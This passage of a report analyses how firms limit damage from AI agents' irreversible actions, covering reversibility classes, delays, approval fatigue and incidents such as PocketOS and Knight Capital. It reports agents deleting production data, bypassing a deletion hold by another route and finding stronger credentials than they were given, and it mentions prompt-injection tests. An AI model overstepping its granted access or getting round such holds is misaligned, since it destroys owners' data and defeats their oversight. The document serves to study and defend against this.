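Amazon goes further and blames permissions alone. TechTarget recounts a *Financial Times* report of February 2026, in which an unnamed source said that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon answered that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It said the cause was a misconfigured role, which could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this explanation, though the explanation may be correct. Even if the role made the mistake possible,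 a person with the same role might have noticed it before doing as much damage.

A commentary on PocketOS from the technology publisher O'Reilly puts most of the blame on a token that was too powerful and never expired, but adds that a person making the same mistakes would have made them much more slowly and might have noticed part way through. This is plausible for PocketOS, where the agent took several steps before it deleted anything. But the GitLab incident shows that working at human speed doesn't guarantee noticing a mistake in time. The engineers there had been struggling with the standby server for about half an hour, and the one who ran the command still noticed the mistake only after starting it.

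The loss model can separate the effects of speed and permission by changing one at a time. In the worked case, an agent as slow as the clerk would overwrite 60 records in ten minutes, which is 99,940 fewer than the actual 100,000. An agent working at full speed but limited to 1,000 records would overwrite 99,000 fewer. These reductions add up to nearly twice the actual damage because the agent needed both speed and broad permission to cause most of it, so it makes no sense to divide the blame between them in percentages.

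If the agent instead empties the table with one command, slowing it to a human pace prevents nothing, because a clerk who types the same command does the same damage in the same time. Only a narrower permission helps. Excessive permission is access the task doesn't need, and it matters more than speed in cases like PocketOS, where neither the agent's task nor the token's intended use required the ability to delete a production volume.

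The speed of noticing, stopping and undoing a mistake matters most when a task needs to reach the whole system. Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects websites. Its *Code Orange* (2025) describes two failures in late 2025 that began with changes to Cloudflare's own settings. One was an automatic update to a bot-detection system, and the other was a change staff made while responding to a security flaw. Each wrong setting took down the network within seconds. The first failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. The system that spread the changes was meant to update data centres around the world, so a permission narrow enough to stop the bad updates would also have stopped the good ones.

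Cloudflare slowed the changes down instead. Most of its internal settings now go out in stages, with automatic health checks between stages and an automatic return to the old version if a check fails. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is the company's own forecast, but the reasoning fits the model. Staging lowers $r$, and the automatic checks make $T$ shorter than any human team could, so $r \times T$ stays well below $B$ even though $B$ is still the whole network.

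GitLab chose to work on faster recovery, hourly snapshots and clearer labels showing which server an engineer is using, rather than restrict its engineers, because a safer delete command protects against only one of the many ways to lose data. These changes lower $R$ and $P$ but do not affect $B$ or $r$. That seems a good choice for a company with a modest number of careful engineers and a database it can restore from a copy, because $q$ is close to zero and the first term of the loss hardly matters. If the command had paid out 5,000 mistaken refunds instead of deleting files, hourly snapshots would not have recovered the money.

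## What makes an action reversible

In the loss model, $q$ is the share of the harm that nobody can undo. It is close to zero for a deleted file with a good copy elsewhere, and close to one for a payment to a stranger who has already spent the money. The value of $q$ depends on more than the action itself. For example, PocketOS could not undo its agent's deletion, but its hosting company could.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the action, the actor who has to undo it and the means of recovery that actor has. A deletion that is reversible on Monday can become irreversible by Friday if the last good snapshot expires in between.

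Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, studied a narrower version of the problem. In *On Reversing Actions*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber ask which actions would return an agent to the state it was in before it acted, when that state is generally unknown. Some actions can be reversed without a record of the earlier state. Pressing a toggle switch twice leaves a lamp as it was, whether it started on or off. Overwriting a postcode can be reversed only if someone kept a copy, because the new value contains no trace of the old one.

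### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions that must all hold before an actor can restore the earlier state exactly:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The actor already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

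Backups and the RPO address only the first condition. Neither PocketOS nor DataTalks.Club met the second, because only their hosting companies could restore the surviving copies. The firm with the wrong postcodes no longer meets the third once a parcel leaves the warehouse. An audit log that lists every old value may meet only the first condition.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to build a scale of five classes. The examples in the table come from their draft labels for real tools, and some of those labels turned out to be doubtful. Git is a program that records versions of a project's files, and a commit is one recorded version.

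| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The three conditions above | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
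| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials and availability | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: the action discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Running any write command on a database | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The class only stops the agent from taking it unsupervised.

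R1 and R2 can be hard to tell apart. In SQLite, a small database stored in a single file, if an agent creates a table that numbers its rows automatically and then drops it, an empty internal table remains. The leftover is harmless, but the database is no longer exactly what it was, so dropping the table is compensation rather than restoration.

The class applies to a tool call with its particular arguments. Each tool starts with the class of the worst action it can take, and rules lower the class for narrow kinds of call that someone has shown to be safe. These rules are easy to get wrong. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that writes data. A company can also lower a class by changing its own setup. If it saves a copy of a private file before each edit, the edit becomes R1, but if the save fails, the edit returns to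 its stricter class. No local rule can lower the class of a disclosure.

### Classes based on inverse actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, start from a different problem, a user who changes the request while the agent is halfway through it. The agent can always discard its recent reasoning by cutting text off the end of its context. Whether it can take back what it did to the outside world depends on the action, and Zhai and colleagues distinguish four classes:

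- Idempotent ($I$): the action leaves the world unchanged, like reading a file.
- Reversible ($R$): an exact inverse $a^{-1}$ exists, so that $\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$. Deleting a file that the agent has just created is one.
- Compensable ($K$): no exact inverse exists, but another action leaves the world in an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
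- Irreversible ($X$): no compensation exists, or it costs too much, as with a settled payment.

The first name, "idempotent," is misleading because an idempotent action isn't necessarily reversible. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file fits this definition, even when the file can't be recovered.

It follows from the definitions that a mistaken $K$ action always costs something to put right, and that a mistaken $X$ action rules out the result the user now wants, however good the agent's planning is. Zhai and colleagues measure a task's exposure to both with a reversibility ratio:

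$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of tools in } I \text{ or } R}{\text{number of tools available for task } T}$$

They infer that an agent taking $n$ steps will, on average, take at least $(1-\rho)n$ that are hard to undo. That holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for paying has $\rho = 0.9$ whether it pays once or five thousand times.

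In the experiment, agents worked through simulated tasks such as planning an event. Immediately after the first compensable action, a new request contradicted it. The proposed method goes back to just before the earliest conflicting $K$ or $X$ action and replans from there. With DeepSeek-V3, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for the finished work, against 3.17 for starting over, and discarded 0.78 finished steps per run, against 11.41. The score fell from 3.70 when every tool was reversible to 2.92 when a quarter were. Irreversibility probably explains only part of that fall, since agents that knew the final request from the start also did worse (3.89 and 3.36). The tools were already labeled with their classes, so the experiment does not test whether anyone could classify real tools correctly.

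A single scale also leaves out properties that matter during recovery. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes five properties of an action, including whether repeating it is harmless and whether its order relative to other actions matters. These properties vary independently. Suppose a connection drops and an agent can't tell whether its last call took effect. Repeating a deletion is safe, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice. Neither fact can be inferred from how reversible the action is.

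### Searching for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to undo an agent's tool call before letting it through. A person first writes rules for each tool, stating which other tool undoes it and what is lost in undoing it. When the agent proposes a call, the gate checks those rules against the current state of the database and tries to assemble a complete sequence of undo steps.

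Each undo step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$. An exact inverse scores $w$, the rule-writer's confidence in the rule, which can be at most 1. A change that the same tool can undo under a stated condition also scores $w$ if the condition holds. A compensation scores $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ stands for a loss such as a cancellation fee. Using up something irreplaceable scores 0, and so does sending anything to the outside world. The whole sequence $\pi$ scores as much as its weakest step:

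$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

The gate blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. A sequence with steps at 0.99 and 0.81 passes, but one outgoing email reduces the score to zero. Under the airline rules, no tool has an exact inverse, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on $\tau^2$-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with six models in three businesses. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points (out of 1) on airline tasks, but most retail scores fell, by as much as 0.24. In the retail tasks, the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often legitimately want.

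The search itself may not have helped, even with the airline. In a separate test with one model, the researchers kept only the rules for exact inverses. Since the airline has none, the gate refused nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full set of rules. A gate that refused every change might therefore have done as well. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, and the program never runs an undo sequence to check that it works.

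### How well the five classes held up

Waghmare and Sufi's study is the most detailed attempt so far to check such labels against real tools. It covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed the labels for 150 tools, deliberately including every R1 and R2 tool, and left two tools unrated for lack of evidence.

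| Class | Tools with this draft label | Share of all 536 | Label kept in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

Most of these tools only read. Of the 203 that do more, 115 (57%) have the R4 label.

The review matched the draft label for 75 of 148 tools (51%), gave a stricter class to 67 and gave a more lenient one to six. Because the review oversampled the rare middle classes, 51% understates the agreement across the whole registry. Weighting each class by its real size gives about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the reviewer was a co-author of the paper and, for 139 of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. At least one of those proposals was wrong, because it gave R0 to a search tool that can also write its results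 to a file.

Developers can attach safety hints to MCP tools to indicate whether a tool only reads, can destroy data or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the result with their labels. The two differed for 118 tools, with the hints stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Ten tools with a draft label of R4 were marked read-only in their hints. Part of the mismatch arises because the hints cannot express compensation, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were classified differently. Trofimov and Novikov examined the hints on 98,291 tools and likewise found them too coarse to show whether an action can be compensated.

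The next test measured how often such labels would interrupt an agent. Waghmare and Sufi counted the calls in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at which their gate would have required a person's approval. The runs came from $\tau^2$-bench and from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in what they read. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a plain rule that requires it before every write. The two counts were identical in five of the seven task areas, so the finer scale did not reduce approvals there. Of the 770 runs without an attack that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

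The gate did better on the attacks. In 29 of the runs where an attack succeeded, the attack could be tied to a particular call. The gate would have asked for confirmation before all 29 calls, compared with 18 for the plain rule. All eleven extra catches were web requests, which the gate treats as R4 once the agent has read any data, because a request to an attacker's address can carry that data out. If web visits count as ordinary reads, the gate also catches only 18. The gain therefore comes from one rule about leaks, which could be added to a plain read/write rule too.

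Saving a copy before each file edit should move edits into R1. This would have removed one of the 1,904 requests, as well as 14 requests from runs with a planted instruction. These figures are projections from recordings, so nobody knows what the agents would have done after a refusal, or whether people would have approved the right calls.

### Undo methods put to the test

In a final group of experiments, Waghmare and Sufi carried out actions and then tried to undo them. In the file tests, an agent edited a file, and in some trials another person edited it afterwards. Restoring the saved copy worked every time if nobody else had edited the file, but it erased the other person's edit in all eight trials that had one.

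Git and SQLite produced similar results in 16 scenarios with six tools. The usual way to undo a commit worked in the ordinary case. During an unfinished merge, it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. After a colleague had added another commit, it removed the colleague's commit from the top of the branch and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, dropping a new table made the database look exactly as it did before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table. A check that compares only the before and after states would report this as a success.

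Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a formatted editor, while a page that saved every keystroke locally lost nothing. Closing a tab is labeled R3, but its actual reversibility could be anywhere from R1 to R4, depending on the page.

Each scenario used a few text samples, and the researchers chose the scenarios to probe particular labels, so the tests don't provide a failure rate. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that an undo always works. The study's 738 checks of the classification rules all passed, but they are weaker evidence because the expected answers came from the same rules.

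### Hard cases

When an agent posts a confidential price list in a public channel and deletes it a minute later, the channel looks as it did before, but some people may have already read the list. Waghmare and Sufi class such a post as R4 for this reason, and the *POLAR* rules give any outgoing message a score of zero. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, since the sender can send a correction. These classifications differ on whose acceptance counts. A correction may satisfy the sender, but a customer may have already used the prices to negotiate with someone else. Trofimov and Novikov call this phantom compensation, as when a sender withdraws an offer but the supplier's reaction to it stands. An undo button hides this problem, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that tries to avoid hiding it by marking the steps it cannot take back in the preview of a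 rollback.

The third condition is also hard to apply consistently. Waghmare and Sufi disregard incidental notifications, such as the automatic email sent when someone edits a shared document, but they concede that distinguishing these from deliberate disclosure needs clearer guidance.

Refunding a mistaken payment returns the amount but may leave fees or an overdraft behind, so it is compensation. It fits R2 if the remaining cost has a known limit. A refund can also be a mistake: if an agent loses its connection during a payment and refunds the customer without checking whether the payment went through, it may return money it never took. Recovering a mistaken refund is harder than making one because the firm usually needs the customer to cooperate. Needing that cooperation fails the second condition and suggests R3.

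The number of payments matters as well as the kind. One refund has a small, limited cost, but an agent working at machine speed can make 5,000, all in the same class. The *POLAR* score doesn't reflect quantity either, since a sequence of 5,000 steps at 0.81 still scores 0.81. The pre-approved budget that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for R2 is based on the total, so it may matter more than the class for a fast actor.

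An agent's edit to a shared file can meet all three conditions when it happens and stop meeting them an hour later. If a colleague has since added a paragraph, restoring the old file deletes that paragraph too, and the restore is itself irreversible unless somebody saves the current version first. A clean restore is possible only until the next person edits the file, which on a busy system may be seconds after the mistake.

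A leak of personal data can be irreversible even when the system needs no recovery. If an agent reads customer records and sends them to a stranger, the database is unchanged and there is no downtime. The firm meets its RTO and RPO, and $q$ is close to one. The firm can reset a leaked password, but it can't change a customer's date of birth. Reading is R0 and a web request often is too, so a gate that judges each call separately will miss the leak.

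### Disputed labels and strict defaults

A company that lets an agent act alone on R0 and R1 calls has to trust the labels, but there is reason to doubt them. One of the labels' authors changed about half of those they reviewed. Developers' hints conflict with a quarter of the labels, and researchers disagree about where even a sent email belongs on the scale. One could reasonably conclude that such labels are unfit for deciding what an agent may do.

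Much of this dispute doesn't affect permissions, however. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's gate refers R2, R3 and R4 actions alike to a person, so it makes no difference whether a tool is labeled R3 or R4. The gate depends only on whether a person should be asked, and the draft labels and the review agree on that for 110 of 148 tools. Simpler questions seem to get more consistent answers. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two AI models labeled tools as destructive or not and agreed on 89% of them.

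Waghmare and Sufi protect against missing knowledge mainly by defaulting to R4 for any call the classifier doesn't recognise, so an unfamiliar tool leads to an unnecessary question instead of a lost database. This can produce many questions. Yao and colleagues estimate that if applications asked before using every tool whose developer hadn't marked it as safe, the share of cases in which a destructive tool runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But applications would also ask in 82.6% of cases involving harmless tools, up from 32.5%, and people who have to answer that often may stop reading the questions.

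The default also doesn't help when a tool's label is wrong. For 38 tools, the draft and review labels differed on whether the agent should ask first. In 36 of those cases the draft label would let the agent go ahead, and 30 of those 36 labels were R1. The review kept 30 of the 34 R4 labels it examined. The draft labels are therefore a better reason to stop an agent than to let it proceed. A company could adopt the R4 labels mostly unchanged. It should treat an R1 label as an untested claim that the undo works, and test that undo on its own system, while someone else is making changes, before an agent relies on it.

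## Delays and approvals before an irreversible action

A company has to catch an irreversible action before it takes full effect. It can delay the action so that people have time to cancel it, or require a person's approval first. In the loss model, a delay lowers $q$, the irreversible share of the harm, because an action canceled in time does little lasting damage.

### How a delay creates an undo window

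The most familiar kind of delay is soft deletion, in which a system hides deleted data but erases it only later. In Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, a cloud service that stores passwords and encryption keys, a deleted item stops working at once but stays recoverable for 7 to 90 days. The default is 90 days, which Microsoft says gives users enough time to notice an accidental deletion. Erasing the item sooner takes a second command, called a purge, and a separate permission. A company can also turn on purge protection, which blocks purges until the period ends. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*, nobody, including Microsoft, can override it.

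Encryption keys need this protection more than most data, since losing a key means losing everything encrypted with it. AWS makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it destroys a key. The key stops working as soon as the wait begins, so programs that need it start to fail while the deletion can still be canceled. AWS says customers can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key during the wait. The warning may come late, because a running service may not need the key again for some time.

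A payment has to be delayed before the money leaves. Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank must form that suspicion by the end of the day after the order and can then wait up to three more days, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) describes how the bank uses this time to question the customer or a third party. *Finalised Guidance* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, says the policy targets scams that trick people into sending money. The policy would not normally cover an AI agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake, because nobody has committed fraud. A firm that wants protection against its own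 agent's mistakes needs to hold payment orders itself before they reach the bank.

Blockchain transactions are generally final, so some smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) include a time lock, which enforces a minimum wait between scheduling a change and carrying it out. OpenZeppelin's ready-made contract code has separate roles for proposing, cancelling and executing a change. Hyperlane's *Govern with timelocks* gives an example with a one-day minimum, in which a separate vetoer or security council can cancel the change. Keeping these roles separate is useful if the proposer is an AI agent, since an agent that has proposed a harmful change may see no reason to cancel it.

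| Delay | Length | Who can cancel the action | Who can shorten the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion in Azure Key Vault | 7 to 90 days | A user with permission to recover deleted items | A user with permission to purge, or nobody if purge protection is on |
| Destruction of an AWS key | 7 to 30 days | An authorised user | Nobody can go below 7 days, and an administrator can set a higher minimum |
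| Hold on a suspicious UK payment | Up to 3 days after the end of the day following the order | The bank, by refusing to pay | The bank, which must wait no longer than necessary |
| Time lock on a contract | At least 1 day in Hyperlane's example | Anyone with the cancelling role | Nobody directly, because a change to the minimum delay must itself wait |

An account with the administrator role on a time lock can take the cancelling role away from other accounts. OpenZeppelin advises any outside account with the administrator role to give it up promptly.

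### Railway's 48-hour delay

The 48-hour delay that PocketOS's agent bypassed covered only deletions made through Railway's dashboard. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* described the design before the incident. A user who deletes a volume in the dashboard must be an administrator and must pass two-factor authentication if the account has it. The system then sets a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If somebody cancels, it restores the volume. If the process hits an error, it clears the deletion time so that the data stays in place.

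The published code also contains a path that deletes a volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay, lacks the user's identity, or lacks a reference to the change. Missing information therefore leads to irreversible deletion, which is the wrong default. It isn't clear whether the agent's call took this path. Abdelwahab later explained that customers' deployment scripts relied on the API carrying out commands immediately. The gap was known inside Railway, because the employee who replied in *Postgress volume lost* had already told a customer about it.

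Railway then extended the delay to the API and delayed the deletion of the backups. The same call from the same agent would now start a 48-hour countdown. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so he would have had almost two days to cancel.

The change has confused some customers who want their data gone. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, August 2026) describes several attempts to delete an unused volume, most of which reported success even though the volume stayed in the list. Railway's support bot replied that the volume was in its 48-hour window and that even staff could not shorten the wait. Another customer had kept repeating the command for the same reason (meirelon, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). An AI agent could make this mistake much faster and move on to more drastic commands, so the volume list should clearly mark volumes awaiting deletion.

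### How long a hold should last

A hold of length $H$ works only if

$$H > T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{cancel}}$$

$T_{\text{notice}}$ is the time from the actor's request until somebody realises the request was wrong. $T_{\text{cancel}}$ is the time that person then needs to find and use the right control. The actor must also be unable to waive the hold.

Firms should plan holds around their slow response times. Suppose an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday and staff next read their email at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. A 48-hour hold would already have expired. If cancelling the deletion takes an hour, the firm needs a hold of more than 65 hours or someone who reads alerts at the weekend. ClickHouse's eight-minute window for recovering dropped tables is useful only to a firm with an automatic alert and an engineer on call.

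Cancelling can also take longer as the number of actions grows. If an agent queues 5,000 wrong deletions among legitimate ones, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, cancelling takes almost 42 hours. A 48-hour hold would then leave about six hours to notice the problem. A control that cancels everything one agent has requested since a given time would avoid these individual checks.

An actor can bypass a hold by taking a route it does not cover, as PocketOS's agent did, or by using a permission to end the wait early. For example, an agent with permission to both delete and purge in Key Vault could do both within seconds. Withholding the purge permission helps, but agents sometimes find stronger credentials than the ones they were given. Purge protection is safer because even an administrator cannot bypass it.

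### What a 48-hour delay costs

Suppose a software firm deletes 500 gigabytes a day, mostly from old test systems. If it delays every deletion by 48 hours, it always stores an extra 1,000 gigabytes. At an assumed price of $0.15 per gigabyte per month, that costs $1,800 a year. Staff time spent working around pending deletions might cost another $1,800, for a total of $3,600.

The hold avoids an expected loss of $p \times f \times L$ a year, where $p$ is the yearly chance of a disastrous deletion, $f$ is the share of such deletions that somebody cancels in time, and $L$ is the loss from one of them. With $p = 5\%$, $f = 90\%$ and $L = \$200{,}000$, the hold saves \$9,000 a year and is worth having. It breaks even at $p = 2\%$, or one such deletion every 50 years.

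These figures are invented, and either of two changes would reverse the result. If the firm had a good backup that the agent couldn't reach, $L$ might be only $20,000, and the hold would save $900 a year but cost $3,600. If the firm instead deleted 50 terabytes of temporary files a day, storage alone would cost $180,000 a year. Even one disastrous deletion every year would not quite justify that cost, so the firm should exempt temporary files from the hold.

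### Why human approval is a weak gate

The other way to stop a wrong action is to have the agent show a person what it proposes to do and wait for an answer. The median decision on an ordinary approval prompt took 16.3 seconds in an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, a person would need about 453 hours to approve 100,000 record edits one by one. In practice, people approve a whole job or a type of command, so one careless approval can cover the entire database.

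People also approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything.

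In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own data at stake and may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live system, but that would not explain why they missed the command more often later in the session.

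This decline is usually called approval fatigue, and other studies have found signs of it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners and found that 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time, while 20.6% approved them by default. However, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain higher privileges. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in reviews of AI-written code. Among people who reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rates rose by about nine percentage points for each of three agents. Better code could explain some of the rise, but its similar size across agents suggests that the reviewers changed too.

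Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise a long task, but it can't stop a single destructive call like the one at PocketOS.

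Even an attentive approver may not be able to tell what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Grigorev approved the command that destroyed DataTalks.Club, so reading the command is not always enough either.

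Better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge twelve requests each, half of them malicious, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
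| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final gain, between the log version and the consequence version, may be due to chance because only 20 people used each version. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are malicious.

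Showing fewer prompts may not make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the out-of-scope ones, and 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet without being asked to. Another group set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The groups are not fully comparable because Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, and that group saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask".

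### Which actions need a gate

Delays and approvals can get in the way of legitimate work. Automated deployment often deletes something and recreates it under the same name, but a soft-deleted key vault keeps its name until the retention period ends. Delays can also conflict with the EU's data protection law, which requires erasure "without undue delay" and generally gives organisations a month to act on a request. A 48-hour hold fits within that month, but 90 days is too long. A firm that erases customer records by destroying their encryption key therefore needs a shorter retention period, which in Key Vault it must set when it creates the vault.

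Some actions are too urgent to delay, such as cutting off a stolen encryption key, but often the urgent part is reversible and only the irreversible part has to wait. AWS recommends disabling a key rather than deleting it if there is any doubt, and an administrator can enable it again later. This doesn't work for everything. If a time lock delays a change for a day so that honest users can object, attackers can use that day to exploit the flaw the change would fix.

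The best reply to these objections is that few actions need a gate. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made through its public API and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. The estimate is rough, since an AI model classified the calls and about half of them were for software engineering. Irreversible calls are also much easier to count afterwards than to identify in advance. Waghmare and Sufi's gate, for example, would have triggered more than one approval request per run on average.

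Even if only 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible, one person can have too many to review. An agent that makes 10,000 calls a day would make 80 irreversible ones. Reviewing them at 33 seconds each would take only 44 minutes, but after fifty prompts, Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty.

Automated reviewers can reduce the number of approval prompts. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. But an early version of Anthropic's automated check, which blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

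A company should use a delay wherever an action can wait, because a delay still works if nobody is paying attention when the agent acts. It can reserve human approval for the few irreversible actions that cannot wait, such as an urgent large payment. The approval prompt should show what the action will change, how many things it will affect and whether anyone can reverse it.

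## Incident response when people are slower than the fault

Some wrong actions will get past any delay or approval, and the loss then depends on how quickly someone or something stops the actor. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program and lost more than $460 million. The program had no AI in it, but it did damage faster than Knight's staff could work out what was wrong, and the owner of an AI agent would have the same problem.

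### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, had used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything switched it on.

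In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, to switch the new code on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

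The first warning came at 8:01 on the morning the programme started, 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had received some orders for early trading, and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the open. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Stopping the router then would have cost very little.

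After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started sending orders and did not stop. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. By the time Knight stopped the server, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

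Senior staff saw a large volume of unexplained positions building up right at the open, so noticing that something was unusual took very little of the 45 minutes. The positions were collecting in an account that held leftover positions from several sources, and nobody could quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market.

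The team made things worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders triggered it there too. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a failed update, and it would have been a good guess if the new code had been at fault.

### A limit that nobody had connected

Knight already had several controls that might have stopped the router or at least raised the alarm.

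| Control | What it did | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Error emails | Reported the fault 97 times before the open | Nobody treated them as alerts |
| Price cap | Kept prices within 9.5% of the best quote | It did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the open |
| Limit on the account | Set a maximum position of $2 million | Knight had not linked it to the sending of orders |
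| Position monitor | Showed positions after each trade | It raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Automatic shutdown | Stopped trading when losses passed a limit | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

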